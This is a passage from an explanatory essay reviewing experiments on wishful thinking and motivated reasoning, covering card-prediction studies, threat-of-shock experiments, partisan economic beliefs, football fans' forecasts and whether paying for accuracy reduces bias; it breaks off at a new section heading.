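The psychologists David Melnikoff and Nina Strohminger argued in 2024 that wishful thinkers may be reasoning correctly from unusual evidence, their own feelings. They focus on the affective prediction error, the difference between how people expected to feel and how they do feel. Once people have a goal, their feelings tend to support the conclusion that suits it. For example, two lawyers on opposite sides of a case might each start with a 50% belief that her own client is in the right. They read the same ambiguous statement, and each is pleasantly surprised by the parts that help her. If each thinks this feeling is 1.5 times as likely when her client is in the right as when he isn't, her belief rises to 60% under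 Bayes' rule. The lawyers now disagree, even though they started with the same belief, read the same statement and calculated correctly. Any mistake is in how strongly they treat the feeling as evidence about the case.

Melnikoff and Strohminger reported support from five experiments. Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, reran the analyses. They fully reproduced the results of two experiments after rewriting some incomplete code. The findings of the first three also held when Borghi and Shankar put back people who had failed attention checks. They couldn't find the data for the fourth experiment, and could only partly reproduce the fifth. Their reanalysis checked the calculations, so it doesn't show whether new participants would behave the same way. It is also unclear how much affective prediction errors have in common with the prediction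 errors that train a critic. *Trial-by-trial learning signatures in self-reported affect that require introspection* (2025) reports signs of learning in how people rate their feelings, but these depended on introspection and were unrelated to people's social choices.

This theory resembles Byrnes's suggestion that valence is one of the inputs to the brain's world-model. It attributes the shift in belief to surprise, so unlike the comfort theories, it predicts that a fully expected pleasure will shift the belief very little, however much the person enjoys it.

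Another proposal comes from the way some AI systems plan. In "planning as inference", a system assumes that things have gone well and works out what it probably did to bring this about. A commenter on the online essay *Why Motivated Reasoning?* suggests that the brain does something similar and sometimes loses track of what it controls.

Say the player is equally likely to stay up or go to bed. If he stays up, he has an 80% chance of being tired tomorrow, and if he goes to bed, he will be rested. He scores staying up and being rested at 10, staying up and being tired at 1, and going to bed at 4. A correct planner keeps the 80% fixed because that is the actual chance of being tired after staying up. It values staying up at 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, which is less than 4, so it favours going to bed.

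A careless planner applies the same reasoning to tomorrow's tiredness. For each future in which he stays up, it multiplies the probability by the score, which gives 2 for being rested and 0.8 for being tired. It then puts the chance of being tired at 0.8/2.8, or about 29%. This makes staying up seem worth about 7.4, so he keeps playing. He believes he will feel fine tomorrow because his brain has treated feeling fine as something it can choose. This can happen even if the belief gives him no comfort.

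The commenter offered this as a loose intuition, and I know of no experiment that tests it directly. It would best explain beliefs that people form while they plan. But Engelmann and colleagues found wishful thinking about electric shocks that participants couldn't influence, and their data suggest that participants didn't think their answers affected the shocks. So careless planning probably isn't the whole explanation.

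### Consumption or exploitation?

*Why Motivated Reasoning?* itself proposes something much closer to exploitation. It suggests that people have an old, short-sighted planner and a newer, far-sighted one. The short-sighted planner tries out thoughts until one gets the far-sighted planner to agree, such as a game player's excuse that "this turn isn't a natural stopping point". If the far-sighted planner has learned to judge what is good for the player, and the excuse makes it overrate another half hour of play, then this meets all four conditions for exploitation.

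One reader objected that a gambler who overrates her next lottery ticket seems to get no short-term benefit, unless the belief itself counts as one. Brunnermeier and Parker do count it. If she enjoys the dream of winning enough to justify the price of the ticket, she is paying for a belief much as she might pay for a film. But if her brain overestimates how much she will enjoy the dream, or underestimates what it will cost her, the error in its value predictor makes her worse off.

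These possibilities can lead to exactly the same belief. For the man who fears that his employer will close, the loss from dread is a times the chance of closure he believes in. His a is 0.2, and his best belief is 0.40. If his brain overestimates the relief that optimism will bring and acts as though a were 0.4, it settles on 0.30. His total loss from dread and error is then 0.10, the same as with an accurate belief, so he gains nothing from his optimism. If his brain acts as though a were 0.6, it settles on 0.20 and his total loss is 0.13, which is worse than with an accurate belief. A more anxious colleague, for whom a really is 0.4, also believes 0.30, but her total loss is 0.16, compared with 0.20 for an accurate belief. Both people are equally wrong about the firm, but only he has a faulty predictor.

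Bénabou and Tirole list three signs that distinguish motivated reasoning from simple mental errors: the bias favours whatever is useful to the person, able and educated people are often no less prone to it, and people get angry when the belief is challenged. We would expect exploitation to produce all three too. For instance, clever people may be no less prone to it because they can find better excuses. These signs therefore don't help distinguish exploitation from other explanations of motivated reasoning.

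Rewarding accuracy also does less to separate these explanations than it appears to. People who trade accuracy for pleasant beliefs should become more accurate when errors lose them more reward, but so should people whose value predictors have learned to expect that loss. If rewards fail to reduce the bias, that counts against a finely balanced trade-off, but it could mean that the predictor is faulty or that people can't judge the evidence any better.

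To separate consumption from exploitation, researchers would have to measure both the comfort and the harm that optimism brings. They could ask people waiting for important news how they expect to feel, record their moods until well after the news arrives, and add up the harm from their mistaken plans. They would give a randomly chosen group an accurate estimate of their chances at the start. If the others were happier overall, even after counting the disappointment and bad decisions, their optimism was worth having. If the others had expected their optimism to make them happier but it left them worse off, that would be good evidence of exploitation.

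The length of the wait matters too. When news will arrive immediately, there is no dread to avoid, so someone who values beliefs for how they feel has no reason to distort them. A predictor that learned its values during longer waits might still assign the hopeful belief a higher value. In Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, people were biased even though the threat lasted at most eight seconds, but eight seconds of expecting an electric shock may be long enough to make people want relief.

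## Do desires distort judgments of probability in experiments?

Every theory of motivated belief assumes that what people want can change what they expect. Evidence from outside the laboratory seems to confirm this. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Hoover's expected their candidate to win. In a later survey of more than 1,000 football fans, 93% expected their team to win. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) describes similar links between preference and expectation in betting and even among professional investment managers.

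None of these figures shows that hope changed anyone's expectation. A newspaper that praised Hoover and forecast his victory may have given a supporter both the hope and the expectation. Expectations can also produce hopes, since some voters like to back a winner. And fans usually know more about their own team than its opponent, so they can think of more reasons why their team might win.

An experimenter can rule out these explanations by deciding at random which outcome each person will want, usually by paying them if it happens. The person must also have no control over the outcome. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, so she is right to think she is more likely to win. Krizan and Windschitl found only 17 reports of experiments that met both requirements and asked people for some kind of forecast.

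Forecasts are a hard test for wishful thinking because people usually find out whether they were right, as when they predict a winning card and soon see the result. They may never find out that they have too high an opinion of their own character.

### Predictions and probabilities

Most of these experiments use playing cards. In 1951 the psychologist Marks told children what share of the cards in a pack had pictures and asked whether they expected to draw one. When one card in ten had a picture, nearly half the children expected to draw it if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them one. The effect is smaller in adults. When Irwin gave students a similar task two years later, they expected a marked card 61% of the time if it won points and 48% of the time if it lost them.

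Krizan and Windschitl combined the results separately for each type of forecast.

| Event | Forecast | Samples | People | Average bias | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | Outright prediction | 12 | 841 | Odds ratio of 2.26 | 1.89 to 2.71 |
| Games of chance | Probability or confidence | 9 | 286 | 0.01 standard deviations | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Contests and similar events | Probability | 5 | 409 | 0.20 standard deviations | 0.08 to 0.31 |

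The average odds ratio of 2.26 is about what we would see if people predicted a card 60% of the time when they wanted it and 40% of the time when they didn't. This average leaves out the children in Marks's study, whose result was far larger than any other. The bias looked strongest when half the cards had the mark, though the differences between packs were not statistically significant. Letting people pick their own card usually made no difference, so believing they have a lucky hand doesn't explain the bias.

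When people gave a probability instead, the average bias in games of chance was almost exactly zero, but the results varied widely. In one experiment, hungry people who could win a hamburger were 0.40 standard deviations more confident of drawing the winning card than people who weren't hungry. In another, people who could win money became more pessimistic by 0.63 standard deviations. The averaging method assumes that the true effect is the same in every study, so the interval in the table is probably too narrow.

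The estimate of zero is also less informative than it looks, because anyone who understands probability can answer 50% when an experimenter says that five cards in ten are marked, whatever she hopes. But she can't calculate the answer when she has to predict which card will come up.

People sometimes bet more on outcomes they want, but their bets may not reflect how likely they think those outcomes are. Someone may refuse to bet on a card that would lose her money simply because she dislikes betting against herself.

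### Guessing in a hopeful direction

Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, proposed that people judge the odds realistically and then guess in the direction they hope for. A guess here is a prediction that feels largely arbitrary to the person making it. They tested this "biased-guessing account" against three other explanations. Desire might make the evidence for an outcome look stronger, or it might lower the amount of evidence a person needs before predicting it. The஀third possibility was that the experimenters in older studies, who knew which cards won money, might have revealed this through how they asked for predictions.

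To prevent this last problem, a computer privately told 15 students what each card was worth, and the experimenter never knew. The students made predictions about 30 packs of ten cards. In each pack, one of the two markings won the student $1, lost the student $1 or was worth nothing, and every correct prediction earned 25 cents. Students predicted that marking 69% of the time when it won them $1, 50% when it was worth nothing and 38% when it lost them $1.

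Next, the researchers replaced the cards with trivia questions, such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise. A student might gain a dollar if the true answer was the whale, regardless of which answer she gave. If desire makes evidence look stronger, it should have at least as much effect here, because a vague memory is easier to distort than a stated proportion such as "four cards in ten". But the 39 students chose an answer 58% of the time when it was profitable and 52% of the time when it was costly, and the difference was not significant. Windschitl and colleagues attribute this to people's wish to be consistent. A student who leans towards the lion would feel odd answering "whale", but she can know that a card has a 40% chance and still feel that it will come up this time.

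The bias returned when the questions were nearly impossible, such as which of two unfamiliar men invented the lava lamp. Students then chose the profitable answer 48% of the time and the costly one 31% of the time. For easier questions in the same experiment, the figures were 62% and 53%. The gap for easier questions was not significant by itself, but the gap for nearly impossible questions was not significantly larger, so this comparison gives the theory only modest support.

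The better support comes from experiments that varied how students answered. When students had to name a card, they chose the marking 72% of the time if it won money and 38% if it lost money. When other students rated its likelihood on a sliding scale, their average answers were 53% and 48%, a difference that just missed statistical significance. In the last experiment, each student gave both a statistical assessment, which showed no bias, and a hunch, which leaned towards the card that won money.

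Hopeful guessing costs people very little in the card experiments. If five of ten cards are marked, predicting a marked card is right half the time, and so is predicting an unmarked one. If four are marked, predicting a marked card is right 40% of the time instead of 60%, so a student who does so loses 5 cents on average. Most of the bias appears when a hopeful guess loses people nothing, so it hardly counts as exploitation.

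### An elusive effect

In 1995, Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu questioned whether desire affects probability judgments at all, calling wishful thinking "elusive" after failing to find it in several experiments, which Krizan and Windschitl describe. People judged the chance that a random draw from a display or a jar would produce a particular colour, with money depending on it. None of the four experiments of this kind found significant optimism, and in two people leaned towards pessimism.

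Bar-Hillel and Budescu then tried events with less obvious odds. Telling people to imagine they owned shares in a company didn't make them think it more likely to win a contract. People did think one outcome of such a contest slightly more likely, by 0.15 standard deviations, when it would earn them a ticket for a $75 lottery. A similar ticket had no effect on forecasts of whether the Dow Jones share index would move by 20 points in a week. But the most accurate person in that experiment would also win $20, and comments from participants suggest that this may have suppressed a bias.

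In *Predicting World Cup results* (2008), Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar ran a more natural test using World Cup matches. They promised people money if a randomly chosen team won its next match. These people rated the team's chances higher than people whose money depended on its opponent did. In a follow-up, the researchers offered no money and only described one team as "of special interest", and the shift was about as large. So the first result may not have been wishful thinking. The money may only have given people a reason to think about one team, which would probably lead them to think of ways it could win.

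Attention can also make people too pessimistic about outcomes they want. Krizan and Windschitl ran an experiment in which students would earn more if their teammate beat a rival in a trivia contest. The students were too optimistic about their teammate's chances in easy categories, such as fast food chains, and too pessimistic in hard ones, such as baroque music. They seem to have thought about how their teammate would cope with the hard questions and forgotten that the rival would struggle too.

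This is a serious objection to the small bias in the last row of the table. In two of the five studies in that row, people judged dart throws by members of their own team and of another, and people naturally pay more attention to their own team. But attention doesn't explain the results with cards. A marking that loses a dollar stands out as much as one that wins a dollar, yet students predicted the losing marking less often than one worth nothing.

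### When knowledge is missing

Real forecasts are rarely like card draws or trivia questions. The result of a football match depends partly on chance and partly on facts that a fan could know but doesn't. Windschitl, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, recreated this mixture with toy cars. ("Aleatory" uncertainty comes from chance, and "epistemic" uncertainty from missing knowledge.)

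In the first study, the experimenters made 53 students prefer either a blue team or a yellow team, then had them predict 12 races between the two. The blue car looked faster in four races, the yellow car looked faster in four, and the cars looked evenly matched in the other four. Students could judge a car's speed from its condition and materials, though not with certainty. Some races were on smooth tracks, and others were on a board with bumps and posts that could send either car off course.

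People's predictions favoured their own team's car, and did so more when the two cars looked evenly matched. This agrees with the biased-guessing account, which also predicts more bias on the bumpy board, because a slower car might get lucky there and any prediction should feel more like a guess. But neither the bumpy board nor extra obstacles in a later study produced this increase. Across all six studies, which included a second task with events on a screen, the amount of chance had no reliable effect, though it did matter in one of the two tasks. So people lean towards the outcome they want when the evidence is balanced, but apparently not because they think of the outcome as luck.

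Vague evidence may have a similar effect. Windschitl and colleagues cite an experiment in which Lench and colleagues described the odds in a card game as a range. Predictions were more biased when the range was 10 to 50% than when it was 20 to 40%, though the midpoint was the same.

Park, Windschitl and colleagues (2023), in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, asked why predictions show more bias than probability judgments. The earlier explanation was that a prediction forces a choice, while a probability scale lets a person stay near the middle. Park and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the wording of the question. People seem to answer "Who will win?" with a hunch but look at the evidence when asked "Who is more likely to win?", even though both questions should get the same answer.

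Researchers led people to prefer one side, showed them most of a close basketball game or endurance race, and asked them either to predict the winner or to say which side was more likely to win. Both questions allowed only two answers, but people chose their preferred side more often when asked for a prediction. In one study, this difference came from people whose preferred contestant was less likely to win. Some of them were apparently willing to predict a win for a contestant they would not have called more likely to win.

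Professionals do this as well. Park and colleagues cite a study of petroleum experts, many of whom predicted that a well would succeed while putting its chance of success below 30%. A prediction can express support or a wish to be optimistic rather than what someone believes. Such a prediction may still affect behaviour, for example if a company drills because its expert said the well would succeed.

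### A threat instead of a prize

Nearly all these experiments offered people something to hope for. Economists who did the same got mixed results. In an unpublished paper from 2011, Guy Mayraz asked people to forecast wheat prices from charts. He paid "farmers" more if the price ended high and "bakers" more if it ended low, and the farmers forecast higher prices. But when Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022) repeated the test in *Farmers and Bakers*, people leaned towards the price that would pay them less. Alexander Coutts found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks.

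Engelmann and colleagues suspected that fear affects beliefs more than hope does. In five experiments, 1,714 people looked at patterns and reported which of two types they had seen, such as stripes that leaned left or right. One type carried a threat. In the first four experiments, an electric shock or a loss of money followed that type one time in three, within eight seconds. The other type was safe. People's answers had no effect on the threat, and correct answers could earn them a bonus, so they did best to report what they saw.

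The experimenters measured wishful thinking as accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on threatening ones. Someone who gets 78% of the safe patterns right and 70% of the threatening ones scores 8 percentage points. They kept changing which type of pattern carried the threat, so a habit of answering "left" would cancel out.

| Experiment | People | Task | Threat | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
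|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one pattern | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one pattern | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | General tilt of eight patterns | Losing £1 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Commoner colour among 100 dots | Losing £1 | 8.5 |
| 5, losses | 300 | Tilt of one pattern | Losing £0.50 | About 14 |
| 5, gains | 300 | Tilt of one pattern | Missing a gain of £0.50 | About −5 |

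The differences in the first four experiments were all highly significant, and the shock result was replicated with 50 more people. The effect was larger when the patterns were harder to tell apart. In the shock experiment, it was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and 8 points for the hardest.

Several other explanations fit the results poorly. The threat impaired people's answers least when the threatening pattern was easy to see, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it merely made them clumsy. If people were biased because they thought their answers could prevent a loss, those who understood the rules should have shown much less bias. But in the online experiments with losses, the difference was 8.3 points for the 81% who correctly described what caused the losses and 9.7 for the rest. Attention can't easily explain the effect either, since reminders about the dangerous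 type should, if anything, have made people report it more often.

Engelmann and colleagues began with a trade-off like that of the man who fears his employer will close. In their model, the bias is

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here W is the difference between a person's belief in the right answer when the pattern is safe and when it is threatening. Z is how bad the shock or loss would be, q is the probability of it after a threatening pattern, and σ is how much the person minds waiting for it. M is the bonus for accuracy, and λ is how hard it is to distort the evidence. λ is higher when the pattern is clear.

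As the model predicts for λ, clear patterns reduced the bias. The results fit its other two tested predictions poorly. The model predicts that the bias grows in proportion to Z, but raising the loss from £0.10 to £5 increased it by only 2.7 points, which was not significant. (People's reported anxiety rose only from 3.4 to 4.2 out of 5, so the larger loss may not have felt 50 times worse.) The model also predicts that a larger bonus shrinks the bias. If λ were 1, for example, raising M from 0.1 to 8 would cut it by almost four-fifths. But in the second experiment, raising the bonus from £0.10 to £8 left the bias almost unchanged, at 16.6 and 17.0 points. It did not fall in the third experiment either, where the larger bonus was 200 times the smaller. People took longer over their answers and said they concentrated more when the bonus was larger, so they had noticed the bonuses.

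The dot task was different because effort could improve the evidence. People had up to 40 seconds to decide whether there were more red or blue dots, so they could count them. The larger bonus, again 200 times the smaller, raised accuracy by about 1.6 points but did not significantly reduce the bias overall. It did reduce the bias among the 38% who said they sometimes counted. The 9% who always counted (only 36 people) were right 88% of the time and showed little bias. People decided for themselves whether to count, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result.

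Engelmann and colleagues suggest that people can distort their judgments without penalty up to a limit set by the evidence, but not beyond it. Such distortion looks more like a reflex than a careful trade-off between comfort and accuracy.

The fifth experiment compared losses with gains. One group started with £16 and lost £0.50 whenever the bad pattern appeared, while the other gained £0.50 whenever the good pattern appeared. Both could expect to end up with £8. The first group showed the usual wishful thinking, but the second was more accurate when the pattern brought no gain, which suggests pessimism.

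People may have given these pessimistic answers as insurance rather than because they believed them. Someone who answers "no gain" still has a chance of the £1 accuracy bonus if there is no gain. As this explanation predicts, the reversal was small and not significant among people who described themselves as risk-seeking. The same motive might explain the failed replication of Mayraz's study. Even so, if the brain simply favoured the most appealing belief, hope should have biased people's answers as fear did.

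### How much do beliefs move?

Average accuracy across all participants in the first four experiments was 78.1% for safe patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones. The 8.3-point difference counts the same shift twice, because answering "safe" more often raises the first figure and lowers the second. If half the patterns were safe, participants answered "safe" about 54% of the time.

Hopeful guessing could explain much of this. Suppose that in 100 trials a person sees the pattern clearly 40 times and guesses the other 60, choosing "safe" for 64% of her guesses. She will correctly identify about 78% of the safe patterns and 62% of the threatening ones, a difference of nearly 17 points, as in the second experiment. But her overall accuracy is 70%, the same as if she guessed at random. A larger bonus would give her no reason to change, because when both answers seem equally likely, choosing the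 hopeful one doesn't reduce her chance of being right.

The shock experiment offers the best evidence of a change in belief, because participants also stated how sure they were, under a payment scheme that rewarded honesty. On average, they put the chance that they had seen a threatening pattern at 48.6%, a significant but very small shift from the true rate of 50%. But they gave these figures only after choosing an answer, and on a scale that began at 50%, so a hopeful guess may have influenced the belief they stated.

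The financial harm was small too. Engelmann and colleagues calculate that wishful thinking cost people up to about 87p in expected bonus when a threatening pattern appeared in the second experiment, but they made up most of this by getting more of the safe patterns right. Their overall accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower than when no loss was possible, which cost them about 22p at £8 for a correct answer. In the dot task, overall accuracy was almost the same with and without the threat. If people valued relief during the wait at all, they may have gained overall, so there is little sign of exploitation here.

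People differ in ways that averages don't show. Engelmann and colleagues found that people's bias in one half of their trials correlated with their bias in the other half at about 0.5. Most people were biased towards safety, but some were consistently biased towards danger.

In these experiments, desire consistently affects predictions and guesses, most strongly when the evidence is balanced or hard to read. Its direct effect on probability judgments is small at most and often absent. Fear of a loss produces this effect more reliably than hope of a gain, though only Engelmann and colleagues' fifth experiment compares the two directly.

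In these experiments, the researchers supply the evidence. The effect could be larger in ordinary life, where people can also choose which evidence they see, as Byrnes's reader of news about violent socialists does.

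## Do rewards for accuracy correct motivated beliefs?

In the shock and loss experiments, larger bonuses reduced wishful thinking only among people who could improve their evidence by counting dots. Payment has worked better in other studies. One reason the results are mixed is that a bonus can change what people say, how hard they look for evidence, or what they believe. Suppose a woman who supports the president's party tells a pollster that unemployment has fallen, when it has risen. If the pollster offers her $2 for the right answer, she may admit what she already knew. Or she may think for longer, remember a news report and change her mind. If she sincerely believes unemployment has fallen and can think of nothing to contradict this, she will give the same answer.

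### Paying partisans to be right

In American polls, supporters of the president's party usually describe the economy more favorably than opponents do. Unemployment fell from 7.1% to 5.5% between 1980 and 1988, largely under the Republican Ronald Reagan. In 1988, over 80% of strong Republicans said unemployment had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested whether people believe such answers. They asked national samples five factual questions about topics such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. The survey was completed by 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008, when another Republican, George W. Bush, was president. Some respondents earned $1 or $2 for each correct answer. Prior and colleagues defined bias as the percentage of answers that erred in favour of a person's own party minus the percentage that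 erred against it. Across both surveys, bias was 11.5 points without payment and 6.1 points with it.

In 2008 they also tried simply telling people that it was really important to answer as accurately as they could, and this worked as well as money.

| 2008 survey | Errors for own party | Correct | Errors against own party | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 |
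| Request for accuracy | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 |
| $2 per correct answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 |

Prior and colleagues suggest that some people may have known the truth but given the answer that favored their party, while others may have made a lazy inference, like a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate and assumes it is high because a Republican is in the White House. The table suggests that the first explanation wasn't the main reason in 2008. People who knew the right answer would have switched to it, but the request barely raised the share of correct answers. Errors against people's own party became more common, as if people who didn't know had started guessing in a less partisan way. In 2004, payment raised the share of correct answers from 31.5% to 37.2%, so some of those people could do better when they tried.

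Incentives reduced bias only among people who knew a fair amount about politics, who were also the most biased group without incentives. Prior and colleagues conclude that knowledgeable partisans are more eager than others to give answers that favor their party, not more biased in how they see the economy. All these estimates are rough, since the 5.4-point fall in bias across the two surveys has a standard error of 2.6.

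*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) found that small payments for correct answers sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions. Also paying some people for answering "don't know" reduced the gap further. This second payment could matter to people who are guessing. If a correct answer earns $1, someone who has no idea which of three answers is right earns 33 cents on average from any guess, so she may as well pick the one that suits her party. If "don't know" earns 50 cents, she will choose it unless giving her party's answer is worth more than 17 cents to her. Part of the party gap therefore comes from people who know that they are guessing.

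Later experiments also found that paying people for accuracy narrows the gap but does not close it. Payment reduced partisan bias in Americans' judgments of news headlines by about 30%, mainly because people became more willing to accept true stories from the other side. It reduced the gap in inflation forecasts by about 70%.

The disagreement that disappears when people are paid for accuracy may also be sincere. Someone may make a lazy partisan inference and still believe it until a pollster offers her money to think again. Prior and colleagues also cite Gerber and Huber, who found that after an election, spending rises in places where many people backed the winner. People don't buy things just to cheer for a party, though they may reasonably expect the new government's policies to benefit them.

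### Football fans who mean it

Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, tested larger rewards on people with stronger wishes. Early in the 2010 season, they asked 770 American football fans to predict the winner of one game. About half predicted a game involving their favourite team. The rest, the "neutrals", predicted a game involving neither their favourite nor least favourite team. A correct prediction earned a gift certificate for either $5 or $50.

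Fans picked their own team 81.0% of the time for a $5 reward and 75.7% of the time for a $50 reward, a difference that was not statistically significant. Bookmakers favored the fan's own team in only 54.5% of cases, so fans would have picked their own team at that rate if they had all followed the odds. The excess over that rate fell from about 26 points to 21. With samples of this size, the true fall could be anywhere from nothing to about half of the excess. The upper end is close to what Prior and colleagues found, so the two results conflict less than they first appear to.

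To test whether the fans believed their predictions, Simmons and Massey picked out 313 "true believers", who said that they genuinely believed their prediction and were extremely motivated to be accurate. They also gave their chosen side a better than even chance and said they would be surprised if it lost. The bias persisted among them, even when the reward was $50. But they answered these questions after making their predictions and weren't paid for honesty, so some may only have wanted to sound consistent. Simmons and Massey also cite an experiment by Williams and Gilovich that is harder to explain this way, because people were as willing to bet on their own optimistic forecasts as on gambles with the same odds.

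If a fan sincerely believes her team will win, a bigger prize gives her no reason to change her answer. In the $50 group, fans of weaker teams gave the team they picked a 69% chance of winning on average. A fan who gives her own team that chance would expect switching to lower her chance of the prize from 69% to 31%, an average loss of $19 with a $50 prize and $1.90 with a $5 prize. Payment could make her answer more accurate only if it led her to question the 69%.

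*Hope Over Experience* (Massey, Simmons and Armor, 2011) followed 386 fans who predicted game results nearly every week of a 17-week season. The researchers paid for accuracy and posted everyone's earnings online. Fans predicted a win for their favourite team 69% of the time, though these teams won only about half their games. Practice did not reduce the bias, which was as strong after four months as after four weeks. It remained after the researchers controlled for each team's strength and how much each fan knew about the team, and it was greater in weeks when a fan wanted the win more.

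Over the season, the fans' predictions about their favourite team did become more closely correlated with its results. Massey and colleagues explain how fans could improve in this way and stay too optimistic, using the example of a forecaster whose predicted temperatures are always ten degrees too high. He can get better at telling warm days from cold ones and still be ten degrees out. Similarly, a fan can learn which opponents are hard to beat and still expect too many wins.

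However, the payment gave fans almost no reason to correct this bias. They could earn up to $3.50 a week, minus 25 cents for each point of average error across all the games. A fan who overrated her team by four points in one of 16 games would add at most a quarter of a point to her average error, costing her about 6 cents.

Paying for accuracy has also failed to reduce bias outside sport. Engelmann and colleagues report that Lench and Ditto (2008) found no effect of incentives on optimism about bad life events. Their paper is titled *Automatic optimism*, and an automatic bias would be hard to remove by paying people to answer carefully. Engelmann and colleagues also cite a study by Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, in which incentives had no detectable effect on how far debaters persuaded themselves of the side they argued.

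### Remembering a bad result

The most encouraging evidence that paying people for accuracy corrects motivated beliefs comes from a study of memory. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2020) had people solve ten puzzles from an intelligence test and then put them in groups of ten. Each person estimated their chance of ranking in the top half of their group. A computer then picked three other members at random and told the person whether they ranked above or below each one.

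The random choice matters because people of equal ability can get different news. A person who ranks fifth, for example, has about a 60% chance of beating at least two of the three. Comparing people of equal ability who got good and bad news therefore shows the effect of the news itself. The news is also informative enough that it should change beliefs. Someone with no idea of her rank starts at a 50% chance of being in the top half, and after losing to exactly two of the three she should lower this to about 26%.

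Some people gave a second estimate immediately or 15 minutes later, and others gave it after a month. At first, estimates rose after good news and fell after bad news. A month later, the effect of the good news remained, but most of the effect of the bad news had gone. When Zimmermann paid another group to recall the comparisons after a month, they remembered bad results less accurately than good ones. They also seemed to have suppressed memories of the test as a whole.

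When one group returned after a month, he substantially raised the payment for correct recall. They remembered bad results better, so the memories had survived and people could retrieve them with enough effort. He told another group, just after the feedback, that they would estimate their rank again in a month and that accuracy would affect their pay. In this group, bad news had a significantly larger effect on beliefs a month later.

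The second result is the better evidence that payment can correct a belief, because the higher payment for recall was tested only for its effect on memory, not on people's beliefs about their rank. But even the announcement may have worked simply by giving people a reason to rehearse the answer or write it down. They would probably do the same if they expected a question about something they had no motive to misremember.

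Selective forgetting doesn't always appear. Coffman, Ugalde Araya and Zafar (2021), in *A (Dynamic) Investigation of Stereotypes, Belief-Updating, and Behavior*, gave people feedback on their verbal and mathematical skills and looked at their beliefs and choices a week later. The researchers concluded that motivated reasoning did not explain their results well. A week may be too short for people to forget, or intelligence may matter more to people's pride than these skills do.

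### Real stakes and the prospect of finding out

Outside the laboratory, people get feedback for years, with far more than $50 at stake. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) found that managers who received repeated reports on their own performance still remembered their past results as better than they had been and remained overconfident. Kozakiewicz groups this study with Zimmermann's as work on selective recall.

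More feedback can't correct a belief if the person forgets some of the bad feedback. Suppose a manager has four good quarters and six bad ones, but forgets half of the bad ones. She remembers four good quarters out of seven, or 57%, when the true figure is 40%. After 40 quarters at the same rate, she remembers 16 good ones out of 28, which is still 57%. She is now surer of the wrong figure because it seems to rest on a longer record.

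High stakes at work also differ from a reward for accuracy. A company pays a manager for good results, whether or not she judges her own ability correctly, and believing that she will do well may make her work harder. Her overconfidence could last because it seldom harms her.

Drobner (2022) varied whether people expected to learn their true result. Those who expected to learn it soon gave good and bad news about equal weight, while those who did not expect to learn it gave good news more weight. The prospect of being proved wrong therefore seems to reduce bias even without payment for accuracy, perhaps because a pleasant belief is worth little if disappointment will follow within minutes.

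The wishful thinking that Engelmann and colleagues found when a shock was at most eight seconds away may not conflict with this, because their participants received no feedback on their answers. A shock would tell participants that the pattern had been the dangerous one, but that pattern usually brought no shock, so they could often keep a hopeful answer without learning that it was wrong.

### When payment works

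Payment seems to help when people can find a better answer and have some reason to look for it. Informed partisans could think of an answer less loyal to their party, and Zimmermann's participants could retrieve a memory. People who saw a faint pattern for a moment could do neither, however much they concentrated.

The football fans show why both parts of this condition matter. They answered an online survey, so they could probably have found a better answer by looking up the bookmakers' public odds. But a fan who feels sure has no reason to look. This account comes from comparing experiments that also differed in what people wanted and how much they could earn. A direct test would offer all the fans $50 and show half of them the odds. If the fans who saw the odds were much less biased, the others had lacked evidence or a reason to seek it. If the fans who saw the odds still picked their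 own teams, wanting the win must have affected how they judged the evidence.

This evidence counts against the simplest models in which belief is a calculated trade-off. In the formula p − a/(2b), the bias is inversely proportional to the penalty for error. Simmons and Massey made the prize ten times larger. If losing the prize were the only penalty, the bias should have fallen by 90%, a much larger drop than is consistent with their data.

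A defender of these models could reply that the prize was offered too late. Fans learned of it just before they answered, when their opinion of the team was already well established. Zimmermann's announcement came while people still remembered the bad news, and it changed what they later believed. So people may weigh comfort against accuracy when deciding what to rehearse or look up, and then be unable to revise the resulting belief on demand.

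The limit on wishful thinking may be mental effort rather than money. *Optimistic belief updating and ex post rationalization* contrasts two kinds of model. In Möbius and colleagues' model, people balance the pleasure of a belief against its usefulness for decisions. In Caplin and Leahy's, they balance it against the mental effort of distorting reality. Caplin and Leahy's model fits the shock and loss experiments better, because a bonus in that model does little unless it leads people to clearer evidence.

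If a learned value predictor drives the bias, paying people for accuracy should reduce it slowly. The first offer of $50 should have little effect on someone whose hopeful predictions have never lost her money. After she has lost several prizes, hopeful predictions should start to become less appealing. Someone who calculates the trade-off afresh should respond to the first offer. The 17-week study came close to testing this, but its fans were losing only a few cents a week. Offering fans $50 for each accurate prediction about their favourite team over a season would be a much better test.

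## How do people keep unwelcome evidence away?

An investor whose shares have fallen can put off learning how much he has lost by not logging in, whereas a football fan can hardly avoid finding out whether her team won. People may also give bad news less weight than good news once they have seen it. Either habit could keep a hopeful belief going for years, but researchers have better evidence for avoidance.

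### Investors who look away

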